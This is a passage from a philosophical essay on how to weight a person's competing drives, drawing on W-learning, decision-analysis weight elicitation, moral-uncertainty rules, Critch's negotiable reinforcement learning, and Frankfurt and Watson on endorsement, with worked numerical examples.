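Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount applied to each further step. Inside the square brackets, the first term is the drive's expected return from its own proposal. The terms in round brackets are what it got, which is the immediate reward plus the best expected return from the new state, and the difference is its loss. In his thesis chapter *An abstract decentralised model of mind*, Humphrys writes the same quantity as D − F, the expected return when the robot follows the drive minus the expected return when it doesn't.

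Suppose rest's proposal had an expected value of 8 for rest, but the robot followed achievement instead, leaving rest with a reward of 1 and a discounted future worth 3. Rest's loss is 8 − (1 + 3) = 4. If α is 1/2 and rest's W-value starts at zero, it rises to 2 the first time this happens, then to 3 and 3.5, and approaches 4 with further repetitions.

The leader's W-value stays fixed because a drive that gets its way has an average loss of zero. If the procedure updated the leader too, its W-value would fall until another drive overtook it, and the lead would keep changing forever. With the leader's value fixed, the contest ends when that value exceeds the loss the leader causes each of the other drives. Humphrys calls this fair, because the most likely winner is the drive that would lose the most if another drive won. Humphrys also notes that missing a reward counts as a loss in the same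 way as a punishment. Engineers still use the method, and *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) applies a neural-network version to a software system that must balance response time against the cost of changing its configuration.

W-learning comes closer than felt intensity or price to recording what is at stake for a drive. The difficulty is that the loss depends on who wins instead. Suppose that one evening achievement proposes a study group, rest proposes an early night and company proposes a party, with these losses:

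| Proposal carried out | Loss to achievement | Loss to rest | Loss to company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study group | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Early night | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Party | 5 | 3 | 0 |

All W-values start at zero, and for simplicity each drive learns its full loss in one step. If achievement leads at the start, rest's W-value rises to 4 and rest takes over. Achievement loses only 2 from an early night and company only 3, so rest stays in control. But if rest leads at the start, company's W-value rises to 3 and company takes over. Achievement then loses 5 from the party, so it takes over, and it stays in control because rest loses only 4 from the study group.

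Achievement therefore finishes with a W-value of 2 or 5, depending on which drive led first. Humphrys acknowledges that the winner can depend on the starting point. This dependence may be tolerable when choosing a robot's next action, but it undermines the main reason for preferring strength to influence, which was that strength belongs to the drive itself.

Humphrys also considers measures that don't depend on the other drives. One is the gap between a drive's best and worst available actions. He objects that if a drive doesn't get its way, the action taken will be another drive's proposal, which may suit it nearly as well, so the worst action may never be a real danger. Another measure is the number of standard deviations by which the best action's Q-value exceeds the drive's average. With only two actions, this is exactly 1 for any drive that prefers one of them, however strong the preference,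 so it doesn't show differences in strength.

Even the learned W-values need a common scale. Humphrys explains in *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)* that multiplying a drive's rewards makes it stronger without changing the actions it proposes. In an earlier paper, he tested 125 combinations of reward sizes on a simulated robot with drives for food, the nest and predator avoidance. With rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, the robot gathered 7.22 pieces of food per 100 steps and had 0.05 encounters with predators. With 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, it met no predators but gathered only 0.05 pieces.

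Humphrys adjusts the rewards by hand or by automated search until the robot behaves well, so relative strength is partly an input to W-learning. To choose the scale for a person by looking for good behavior, we would already need a view of how much weight each drive should get.

A drive's W-value can also be low because another drive already produces the behavior that would satisfy it. In Humphrys's simulated house robot, one drive had a substantial reward but hardly competed, because another drive already took the robot to the unidentified humans that were the target of both.

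The same thing happens with clones. If career and recognition each have achievement's full rewards, each loses the full 2 while the early night is winning, for a total of 4. When career wins, recognition loses nothing and its W-value falls towards zero. Halving the rewards brings the total back to 2 while another drive is winning, but rest may then win under a rule that follows only the highest W-value.

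### Asking people for the weights

Nobody can inspect a person's reward functions as Humphrys could inspect his robot's, so it is often most practical to ask the person how much each drive matters. The attribute-splitting experiments mentioned earlier show how unreliable the answers can be.

Weber and colleagues asked people to weight the attributes in value trees that described the same three objectives with three, four, five or six attributes. The more detailed parts of a tree received significantly more weight with several ways of eliciting the weights. Methods that derived weights from judgments about whole options reduced the effect somewhat but did not remove it. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more salient and easier to bring to mind.

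*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* later complicated this by reporting an experiment in which dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. The paper suggests this happens because people's answers mainly reflect the order in which they rank the attributes, and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another.

Weighting drives by rank could change a drive's share when it is split into parts. Suppose a person gives the lowest drive on a list 1 point, the next 2, and so on. With only rest and achievement on the list, the higher-ranked drive has 2/3 of the points and the other has 1/3. If achievement is then split into career and recognition, both ranked below rest, rest gets 3 points, career 2 and recognition 1, so the two parts of achievement together have 1/2. The split has raised achievement's share from 1/3 if it originally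 ranked below rest, or lowered it from 2/3 if it ranked above. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also warn that weights based only on rank order can easily lead to biases.

Asking how important a drive is in the abstract also makes its weight less reliable. In decision analysis, an attribute's weight should grow with the range of outcomes under consideration. Rest should weigh more in a choice between no free evenings and seven than in a choice between three and four. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that people adjusted their answers too little when the range changed. Inferring weights by regression worked better than asking for ratios directly, but did not fully correct the problem. Someone who calls rest "twice as important" as achievement may therefore give much the same answer whether a whole week's evenings are at stake or only one.

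The simplest precaution is to ask about rest and achievement first, then about how achievement divides into career and recognition, so that the division can't change achievement's total weight. But, as with influence, the questioner must already know which drives belong together. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also mention earlier experiments suggesting that an attribute gets more weight when it appears higher in the tree.

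Jacobi and Hobbs try to correct the answers afterwards, using their conjecture that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. In a simple version, a person's stated weight lies some fixed fraction of the way from the equal weight to the true one. That fraction can be calculated by asking the same person with two different lists. Suppose someone gives achievement 0.56 when the list is achievement and rest, but gives its two parts, career and recognition, a combined 0.62 when they are listed separately. The starting points are 1/2 and 2/3, which differ by about 0.17, while the answers differ by only 0.06. The difference has shrunk by 64%, so the person moved 64% of the way from the equal weight to the true one. Applying that fraction to either answer gives achievement a true weight of about 0.59.

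This correction assumes that the true weight and the fraction are the same for both lists, and that splitting a drive raises the answer. For someone whose combined weight for career and recognition fell from 2/3 to 1/2, as in the ranking example, the formula implies that they adjusted twice as far as necessary, which contradicts the conjecture behind the formula. Comparing the two lists still shows that such a person's answers are inconsistent, but this model can't determine which answer is closer to the truth.

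## The view that weight should follow credence

If a drive's weight depends on its influence, a smoker who hates their craving must still give it a large weight, because it governs so much of what they do. Weighting by strength would probably have the same result. If weight depends on credence, it reflects how likely the smoker thinks it is that the craving is for anything worth having, which could be one in a hundred however strong the craving is.

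The idea comes from work on moral uncertainty, which is about how people should act when they don't know which moral theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt begin with the example of someone who packs waterproofs for a walk that turns out dry. That person hasn't decided badly if rain was likely. They assume, without arguing for it, that morality has a similar sense of "should", which depends on how probable the person finds each theory. Some philosophers reject that assumption.

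### My favourite theory

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a diner who must choose between factory-farmed meat and a salad, and would rather have the meat. The diner has a credence of 0.6 in a consequentialist theory that permits both meals, and 0.4 in a theory on which eating meat is seriously wrong. Under "my favourite theory", the rule of following the most probable theory, the diner may eat the meat. The diner then notices that consequentialism has two versions, one that judges each act by its results and one that judges general rules by their results, and has a credence of 0.3 in each. The theory against meat is now the most probable, so the same rule requires the salad, just as rest overtook achievement once achievement's 0.6 was split.

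One repair is to merge any theories that agree about every possible choice. That removes exact copies, but the two versions of consequentialism would stay separate even though they agree about this meal, because they sometimes disagree elsewhere, for instance about breaking a promise when nobody would find out.

Plant also mentions "my favourite option", which adds up the credence behind each option. This gives meat 0.6 and salad 0.4 under either description. But if one version of consequentialism recommended beef and the other chicken, beef and chicken would have 0.3 each, and salad would win again with 0.4.

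Both rules also ignore how much is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with a credence of 0.51 in a theory on which one option is slightly better, and 0.49 in a theory on which it is enormously worse. The "my favourite theory" rule still picks that option.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The most popular rule in this field takes stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. The rule multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by the person's credence in that theory, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. This is the weighted sum with credences as the weights. Dividing consequentialism into two versions that agree doesn't change the totals, because two versions with a credence of 0.3 each contribute as much as one theory with a credence of 0.6.

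Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, apply the rule to a donor choosing between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. The donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which each dollar for deworming is worth five for soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the ratio is the reverse. If d percent of the money goes to deworming, the first theory scores the donation at 5d + (100 − d), or 100 + 4d, and the second at d + 5(100 − d), or 500 − 4d. The expected score is

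$$0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 - 4d) = 260 + 0.8d$$

which is highest when deworming gets everything.

That answer depends on a common unit for the two theories. Doubling every number in the second theory changes the total to 460 − 0.8d, so the soup kitchens get everything instead. Many philosophers doubt that there is any fact about which scale is right.

Even with an agreed unit, a very improbable theory can outweigh much more probable ones. Plant imagines a one-in-a-million credence in a religion on which converting one person is worth saving a billion lives. The expected value of a conversion is then 1,000 lives, so the rule ranks it above saving one life for certain. According to Plant, defenders reply that standard decision theory has the same consequence for ordinary risks. Plant isn't persuaded, because a small chance of a great benefit seems different from a certain result that is very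 probably worthless.

### Credence as bargaining power

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model avoids the common unit. Its players are the moral theories in which the person has some credence, and each has a utility function that ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. The options include lotteries over other options. The weighted Nash rule uses the credences as its weights.

The model also needs a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest the worst available outcome for each theory, the random dictator lottery, doing nothing, or whatever option is best on non-moral grounds. They leave the choice to the person designing the rule, who should pick a point that leads to sensible verdicts.

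Suppose there are only two options, each theory favors a different one, and the disagreement point gives each theory its worst available outcome. The rule then selects a lottery in which each theory's favorite option has a chance equal to the credence in that theory. The result changes if there is also a good compromise option. Suppose the theories give the first option utilities of 1 and 0, the second 0 and 1, and the compromise 0.7 each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the rule selects the compromise for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7, so the exact weights make no difference within that range.

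Improbable theories have less power here than under expected choiceworthiness, but they can still win if the disagreement point is much worse for the other side. Suppose one theory has a credence of 0.99 and another has 0.01. Conceding would leave the first theory 1 unit of utility worse off, and the disagreement point would leave it 200 units worse off than conceding. For the second theory, the disagreement point is no worse than the first theory's favourite option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula then picks the second theory's favourite.

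Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to how the model treats people who want to divide a donation between two causes. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money it receives, the model can support a 60/40 split, but it rates a 60% chance of giving everything to the first cause and a 40% chance of giving everything to the second just as highly. They doubt that people who want to split their money would be equally happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it. They also object that the model's answer can change when the person settles several decisions together.

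In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, one that fixes the unit by giving every theory's scores the same spread. In the published 2024 paper, they call it an open question which of the two is better.

### Dividing resources in proportion

Credence can instead determine how much of a person's money and time is allocated to each theory. Plant proposes dividing these among imagined sub-agents, each committed to one theory, who can spend their shares separately or trade. Peter Singer holds that people in rich countries should give away much of what they have. Under Plant's proposal, someone with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view would give roughly 10%. Under expected choiceworthiness, the high stakes on Singer's view would push the same person towards giving nearly everything they could spare.

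Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this view into Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. If the representatives don't agree on a contract, each spends their own share alone (the disagreement point), so the resources stay divided in proportion to credence unless a contract benefits them all.

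In one case, a donor gives equal credence to a theory on which it is good to create more happy people and a theory on which creating people harms them. Without a contract, half the money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, so the theories' representatives agree to spend all the money on nets.

Some choices can't be divided in proportion to credence. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that recommends pushing a stranger in front of a trolley to save two others. The person must either push the stranger or not. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each representative a lottery ticket, which would create a 10% chance of pushing. One of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, they suggest taking the action most likely to win the lottery.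 When the representatives have no contract to make, this amounts to the rule called My Favourite Option.

Plant tentatively prefers internal bargaining to expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend their version as viable and as a starting point for further work. Neither claims to have a complete rule. Plant, for example, leaves open why sub-agents who are each certain of their own theory would want the person to study more ethics, except to win a larger share.

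Plant says one advantage of internal bargaining is that it doesn't matter how someone divides up the theories. Splitting a theory with a credence of 0.6 into two versions with credences of 0.3 each does leave their combined resources unchanged. But the split does matter for the gains from contracts in Moral Marketplace Theory, which uses the Nash rule without credences as exponents.

For example, two theories might each have a credence of 1/2 and own $500. A foundation will add $300 if all the representatives agree on how to divide it between two charities, one for each theory. If the first charity gets g dollars and value is proportional to money, the rule maximizes g(300 − g), so each charity gets $150. If the first theory is instead listed as two identical theories, each with a credence of 1/4 and $250, the rule maximizes g²(300 − g), and the first charity gets $200. With credences as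 exponents, it would still get $150.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted rule where Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the weighted one, and say the difference is unimportant for their purposes. That seems fair for the cases they discuss, which mostly involve two theories with a fixed description. But the difference matters for a rule about drives, because the unweighted rule makes the result depend on how many names the drives are listed under.

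### Why probabilities add, and when they don't help

Credence is attractive as a weight because of a basic law of probability. If two hypotheses can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. So a person's credences in the two versions of consequentialism must add up to their credence in consequentialism, or they are making a mistake about probability. With power indices or ratings of strength, somebody has to impose that requirement separately.

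But the law doesn't determine the credences. Someone with no idea which moral theory is true might spread belief evenly over the theories they can name, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. The weights then depend on how the theories are listed, as they did with career, recognition and rest. Beside Kantian ethics, consequentialism gets 1/2 if it is listed as one theory and 2/3 if it is listed as two. If it is listed as one and divided later, its two versions still share 1/2. Two equally ignorant people with the same three theories in mind can therefore disagree because one divided consequentialism before assigning credences and the other did so afterwards.

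In empirical matters, evidence often corrects a bad starting point. A forecaster who begins with unreasonable odds of rain can adjust them after seeing many wet and dry days. Moral theories make few predictions that anyone could check in this way, so the effect of the first list may never disappear.

### What it could mean to have credence in a drive

A moral theory consists of claims that can be true or false, but a wish for rest does not, so a person can have credence only in some claim about the wish. Perhaps the most natural claim is that the drive expresses what the person values. This would explain why a smoker can discount a craving for cigarettes, and why someone who longs to work less might give that longing more weight than their habits reflect.

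Suppose a person has a credence of 0.9 that their drive for achievement expresses what they value, and the same credence for their drive for rest. These credences can add up to more than 1 because a person can value both. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives each drive a weight of 1/2. Now suppose the person lists achievement as two drives, career and recognition, which have identical preferences. The same evidence supports the claim about each, so each gets a credence of 0.9. After rescaling, each of the three drives has a weight of 1/3, so achievement has 2/3 in total.

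This is the same result that counting gives. It doesn't arise with moral theories because at most one of them can be true. But the claims about career and recognition are either both true or both false, so the probability that at least one of them is true is still 0.9.

The person can restore the addition by considering complete accounts of what they value. Say they have a credence of 0.5 that achievement and rest matter equally to them, 0.3 that achievement matters four times as much, and 0.2 that rest does. Achievement's weight on these accounts is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and its average is

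$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.53$$

Dividing achievement into two parts doesn't change this average, as long as each account splits achievement's weight between the parts. I think this is a sensible way to deal with doubt about the weights. But each account already gives every drive a weight, so averaging by credence only combines weights that had to be set some other way.

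A second reading concerns whether the drive's goal is good for the person, which can differ from what the person values. A mountaineer may be sure that climbing expresses what she values but doubt that it is good for her. As with the first reading, the claims can all be true together, so duplicates add weight.

This reading also leaves out how good the goal is. Flossing is almost certainly good for someone, while training as a doctor might have only a 0.6 chance of being good for them. Weighting by credence alone would therefore favor the wish to floss over the wish to become a doctor. Multiplying the probability by the size of the benefit would correct this, but it requires a common scale. Such a scale is more plausible here than between rival moral theories, since both benefits go to the same person. Two clones of the same drive would still have to share one benefit, or it would be counted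 twice.

### Trust in a drive's predictions

The third reading treats a drive as a source of expectations that can be right or wrong. The drive for achievement may come with an expectation that working late will be worthwhile, and the drive for rest with an expectation that it will end in exhaustion. A person can then trust each drive according to how accurate its expectations have been.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows how weights can shift with such a record. The paper considers two people who jointly own a machine that acts for them both. They have different goals and different beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would improve one person's prospects without worsening the other's, with each person's prospects judged by that person's own beliefs. Critch proves that for every such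 policy there are starting weights, w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, such that at each step the machine chooses the action that maximizes

$$w_1 P_1(o \mid a)\,E_1[U_1] + w_2 P_2(o \mid a)\,E_2[U_2]$$

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far and a is everything it has done. P₁(o | a) is the probability of those observations, given those actions, under the first person's beliefs. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first person would now expect from the action, by their own beliefs. The effective weight on their utility is w₁ times P₁, so it rises relative to the other person's when the first person's beliefs predict the observations better.

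In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and 10% sure it will look green, and Bob believes the reverse. With fixed equal weights, the robot halves the cake and each gets 20. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. When the cake looks red, each person's starting weight of 0.5 is multiplied by the probability they gave to red, so the effective weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 9 to 1 in Alice's favor. Critch shows that every policy with fixed weights gives at least one of them a lower expected utility than the red-or-green policy.

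Suppose the probability that a late evening will be productive is 0.8 under a person's drive for achievement and 0.4 under their drive for rest. If the two drives start with equal weight, each productive evening doubles the odds in favor of achievement. After three, the odds are 8 to 1, so achievement has 8/9 of the weight. An unproductive evening then multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, which lowers them to 8 to 3.

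After these shifts, the parts of a split drive still have the same total weight that the whole drive would have had. If achievement is split into career and recognition, which start with 1/4 each and have achievement's expectations, each evening's shift multiplies both weights by the same number it would have multiplied achievement's by. The totals also match when the parts' expectations differ, provided achievement's expectation is always the average of theirs, weighted by their current weights.

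Critch points out that a policy that serves only the first player is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine the players' starting weights. If the person starts by weighting career, recognition and rest equally, the odds of achievement to rest begin at 2 to 1 and reach 16 to 1 after three productive evenings. Listing achievement under two names permanently doubles its odds. After the three evenings, achievement's share is about 0.94 instead of 0.89, a smaller difference than at the start, but only because rest has so little weight left to lose.

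That is an odd way to treat rest, because a person's need for sleep doesn't shrink when they are wrong about three evenings. Alice can't complain in the same way about a green cake, since she accepted a bet that she expected to win. The drive for rest involves no such bet, and the person can use the evidence more simply by correcting their expectation about working late. Critch shows that the weights stay fixed when both players share the same beliefs. If a person applies the same corrected expectation to all their drives, they plan better and rest keeps its weight.

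Critch also considers treating the weights as credences about which utility function is "correct", which brings the theorem close to moral uncertainty. Updating them might then feel like finding the answer to a moral question. But this interpretation requires a hidden fact, which Critch calls a fiction, that gives either Alice or Bob both the true beliefs and the right goals. For example, even if someone's fear of parties correctly predicted every awkward silence, the person could still have good reason to go.

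## The view that measured weights have no authority

A drive such as a fear of parties may take up most of a person's evenings or pull very hard and still not be worth following, even if it has been measured accurately. Some critics conclude that no measurement of a drive can settle how much it should count. Some of them say a drive's weight must come from the person's endorsement, while others say every distinct drive should count equally, however weak it is.

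### What moves a person and what the person values

The best-known case for endorsement comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt imagines three people with the same physical addiction, all of whom give in to every craving. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to move him. Frankfurt calls this last desire, about which desire should lead to action, a second-order volition. The "wanton" addict has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would try to renew it if it faded.

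A measure of influence on behavior gives the craving the same weight in all three people. But Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own, because he has sided with the desire to refrain. Sripada (2017) notes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do but differ in whether their actions express their selves.

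Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) relies instead on a distinction between wanting and valuing. What someone "most wants" can mean the object of their strongest desire or the thing they value most. Sometimes the two differ only in degree, as when a person values a second drink a little and wants it a lot. Sometimes a person wants something without valuing it at all. In Watson's example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

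Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, but he still counts what he gives up as a loss. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, so he doesn't think he loses anything by abstaining. A weighted rule could represent the first man by giving the drive a small weight. For the second man, the weight would have to be zero, which no measure of influence or strength would produce while the inclination persists.

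Watson grants that an unsatisfied desire gives a person some reason to act, since it can cause suffering and interfere with other aims. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower may do that as well as satisfying it would.

Suppose someone spends 70% of their free time gambling online, 20% resting and 10% on achievement. The gambling is a compulsion and they see nothing good in it. When calm, they value rest and achievement equally. From the anti-utopia point, the weighted Nash rule again gives each drive a share of the time equal to its weight. It therefore gives gambling 70% of the time under influence weights and none under endorsement weights of 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

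A weight of zero may not be enough, however. If the disagreement point is the person's current division of time, gambling starts with 0.7. The Nash rule doesn't allow any drive to fall below its starting point, so it excludes every plan with less gambling, whatever gambling's weight is. Someone who wants endorsement to decide must take the disowned drive off the list or choose a disagreement point that doesn't protect it.

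Weighting drives by influence also benefits whoever trained or exploited them. Suppose gambling took up 30% of a person's free time until a company redesigned its app to send offers late at night, when the person found it hardest to resist. Gambling's weight then rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and the rule recommends the increase the company wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as concerning the independence and authenticity of the desires that move someone to act, but a measure of a desire's influence records neither its independence nor its authenticity.

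It matters whether someone has changed a person's drives or only helped the person weigh them. The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that would replace someone's goals and attachments and make their life happier overall. It argues that taking the pill could still be worse for a person who would rather honor their present attachments, and it treats such manipulation as quite different from neglecting or misweighing attitudes one already has. A friend who points out that the gambler is exhausted is helping with the weighing, while the company is doing something closer to supplying the pill.

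But outsiders can manufacture endorsement too. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them to want their assigned lives, might have effective second-order volitions. He admits in a footnote that the problem applies equally to his own account. If the company persuades the gambler that betting is a skilled profession, endorsement weights will also shift in its favor.

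Upbringing can have a similar effect. Watson describes someone whose aversion to divorce persists as a conviction that it is wicked, although they no longer see any justification for staying married. The aversion sounds like a value, but the person's current judgement doesn't support it. The gambler's drive for achievement could be like this if it were left over from a parent's demands. Asking people what they approve of is therefore not enough, because they may approve of some things only out of habit.

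### Equal standing for weak drives

Those who favor equal standing also worry about how drives got their present strength. Suppose a person loved writing songs as a teenager, their family mocked them for it, and songwriting now fills one evening in fifty, giving it an influence weight of 0.02. The drive's strength may have faded too, since people often stop wanting what they have learned not to expect. Endorsement may not raise its weight if the person has come to share the family's opinion. Equal standing would give songwriting a full share without anyone having to work out how strong the drive would have been if the family had been kinder.

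This view is modeled on the anonymity condition in May's theorem about majority rule, under which every vote counts equally, including that of a citizen who has spent years too frightened to speak.

Equal standing protects every drive on the list, even a compulsion the person despises. If the gambler's drives are gambling, rest, achievement and songwriting, each has a weight of 1/4, and the Nash rule reserves a quarter of the gambler's free time for gambling. Excluding compulsions would avoid this, but somebody would then have to judge which drives qualify, and the obvious test is whether the person endorses them.

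Voters can also have equal standing without full anonymity. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues weaken May's symmetry condition and find a much richer set of rules that still treat voters equally. For example, suppose nine voters live in three districts of three, and the side that wins two districts wins the vote. Four voters can beat five if two of them live in one district and two in another, so exchanging votes between voters in different districts can change the result, which anonymity forbids. Yet every voter has the same role, because the districts are the same size and work in the same way.

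This suggests putting career and recognition in one district and rest in another, so that naming achievement twice gives it no advantage. But rest would then control its district alone, while career would need recognition's support, so career and rest would not have the same role. A defender of equal standing still has to decide whether achievement or career deserves it.

Weighting drives by count requires a principled way to tell when two drives are distinct. Drives can be distinguished by their object or by their source, and the two tests give different counts. Watson observes that a single desire to eat may have three sources: hunger, a desire to be well nourished and enjoyment of eating. Against one drive for work, eating has 1/2 of the weight if drives are counted by object and 3/4 if they are counted by source. Watson adds that the sources may not be entirely independent, since eating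 may be pleasant only because people have appetites.

A third test would call two drives distinct if they would disagree about at least one choice. This test treats clones as one drive, but it separates almost all other drives. For example, hunger and the pleasure of eating would disagree about a tasteless capsule that satisfies hunger. The theorem of Lee and colleagues also produces endlessly many parts that differ from one another, so this test alone would not limit the number of drives with equal standing.

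### Whether endorsement is another drive

The gambler's wish to be free of gambling sometimes affects what they do, so it could be listed as a drive with its own weight. Watson makes this objection to Frankfurt, arguing that second-order volitions are themselves desires and that adding them to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders".

Suppose the wish to be free of gambling has 10% of the influence on the person's behavior and the other drives keep their proportions, so that gambling has 63%, rest 18% and achievement 9%. If g is gambling's share of the time, the new drive has utility 1 − g. Rest and achievement divide whatever gambling leaves, so the weighted Nash rule comes down to maximizing

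$$g^{0.63}(1-g)^{0.37}$$

which is largest at g = 0.63. Listing the endorsement as a drive reduces gambling only from 70% of the time to 63%. To end the gambling, the person's disapproval would have to decide what weight gambling gets, and its own measured influence can't give it that role.

Frankfurt anticipates a regress, since a person could ask whether they endorse their endorsement, and so on. He answers that someone can commit themselves to a desire so decisively that no question about higher levels remains. Watson finds this arbitrary because the person ends the regress only by refusing to continue it.

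In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) objects to giving higher-level preferences automatic priority. He imagines preferring to stay child-free while wishing he were someone who preferred to be a parent. He could remove the conflict by changing either preference, and he sees no principled reason why the higher-level one should win. Becoming a parent might also change the higher-level preference, and he would then need a third-level preference to choose between the old and new second-level ones.

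In Watson's own account, people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and their answers express their values. These values don't come from inspecting their desires. People can reject one value only from the standpoint of others, so they can't step outside all of them at once and demand a further endorsement. This gives the regress a less arbitrary place to stop. The account doesn't supply numerical weights, though, and Watson accepts that a person's standpoint may contain conflicts that nothing resolves.

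Watson's account doesn't completely separate values from motivation. To value something is partly to want it, and if a supposed value never inclined a person to act, that would be evidence that they didn't hold it. So endorsement has some influence that an observer could in principle measure, but any authority it has must come from something other than the size of that influence.

### Weights among past, present and future selves

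Pettigrew's main subject is a related problem, in which the parties are one person's selves at different times. Each self has its own utility function, on a common scale, and the present self makes the decision by taking a weighted average:

$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \cdots + \alpha_n U_n$$

The weights α add up to 1. Pettigrew finds few requirements that would fix their values, and those he finds are closer to morality than to rationality.

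One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between a job as a conservation officer and training for the police. Conservation suits her present values better, but police work would probably change her values until it suited her slightly better than conservation does now. Suppose conservation scores 6 and would leave her values as they are, while police work scores 3 by her present values and 7 by her later ones. If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, police work scores 3w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − 4w. This is higher than conservation's 6 only if w is less than 1/4.

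Equal weights would bring back the problem of counting. If Aneri's later life is one self, w is 1/2 and she should choose conservation. If it is nine selves, w is 1/10 and police work scores highest, at 6.6.

Pettigrew has a different reason for denying that rationality requires equal weights. People may share few memories, beliefs or values with the selves they will be in fifty years, and a decision that gave those selves as much say as the present one could feel alien to the person making it. He prefers to weight selves by how closely they are connected to the present one, an idea he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Selves may be connected by shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or a sacrifice that one made and another benefits from. An observer could measure some of these connections, but Pettigrew offers them mainly as things to consider when setting the weights, so the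 person still decides what the weights are.

A sacrifice might also be a reason to give a weak drive more weight than its influence alone would give it. If someone went without rest for years to build a career, perhaps rest should now count for more. The analogy is loose, because it is easier to see how a person could owe something to an earlier self than to a wish for sleep.

Someone whose weights favor the present self can lose money, because those weights change as time passes. They may pay in the morning to exchange a free ticket for one musical for a ticket to another, then pay again in the afternoon to change back. Some economists and philosophers treat this vulnerability as proof of irrationality. Pettigrew doesn't, so on his view the risk of such losses can't single out one correct set of weights.

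### What those who measure can reply

A defender of measurement might propose taking the weights only after the person has reflected. Watson identifies people's values partly by what they would say "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", and a measure could use the same condition. Suppose that after a month away from the app, gambling takes up 10% of the person's free time. The 10% is a measurement, but somebody chose the conditions, and a month in a casino would have given a different figure.

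Two of Pettigrew's cases show how hard that choice can be. Bill, a lifelong atheist, becomes terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, has a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest as she dies. Pettigrew thinks Brenda's values have changed, whereas Bill still has his old values but fear has broken their usual connection with his actions. That seems right, but both make the same request. We need a view about which experiences improve a person's judgement before we can treat terror as a distortion and a sculpture as a genuine influence.

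Defenders could instead use measured influence as a default weight that applies until the person objects. This keeps more of the measurement, since most people don't object to most of their drives. The argument that plans fail when they ignore powerful drives is also a practical reason to start from the life the person already leads. But the person still decides each objection, and the default keeps the weights of suppressed drives low. For example, the former songwriter can't object to a weight of 0.02 before noticing that something is missing.

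A third reply is to discount the drives that a person disowns. Each measured weight is multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how far the person accepts the drive, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the gambler accepts rest and achievement fully but gambling only at 0.1, the product for gambling is 0.07 and the other two are 0.2 and 0.1. Gambling's final weight is then 0.07/0.37, or about 19%. The original 70% still has some effect, but most of the change comes from the multiplier, which is a judgement. To be consistent, this method must also leave the wish to quit off the list of drives, since otherwise the same disapproval would count twice.

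Endorsed weights can be divided as easily as measured ones. If a person endorses achievement at 1/2, career and recognition can have 1/4 each, just as they could if the 1/2 had come from behavior. Split-invariance is therefore no reason to prefer measured weights to endorsed ones. It does count against equal standing, unless defenders of equal standing can show that career and recognition were never distinct drives.

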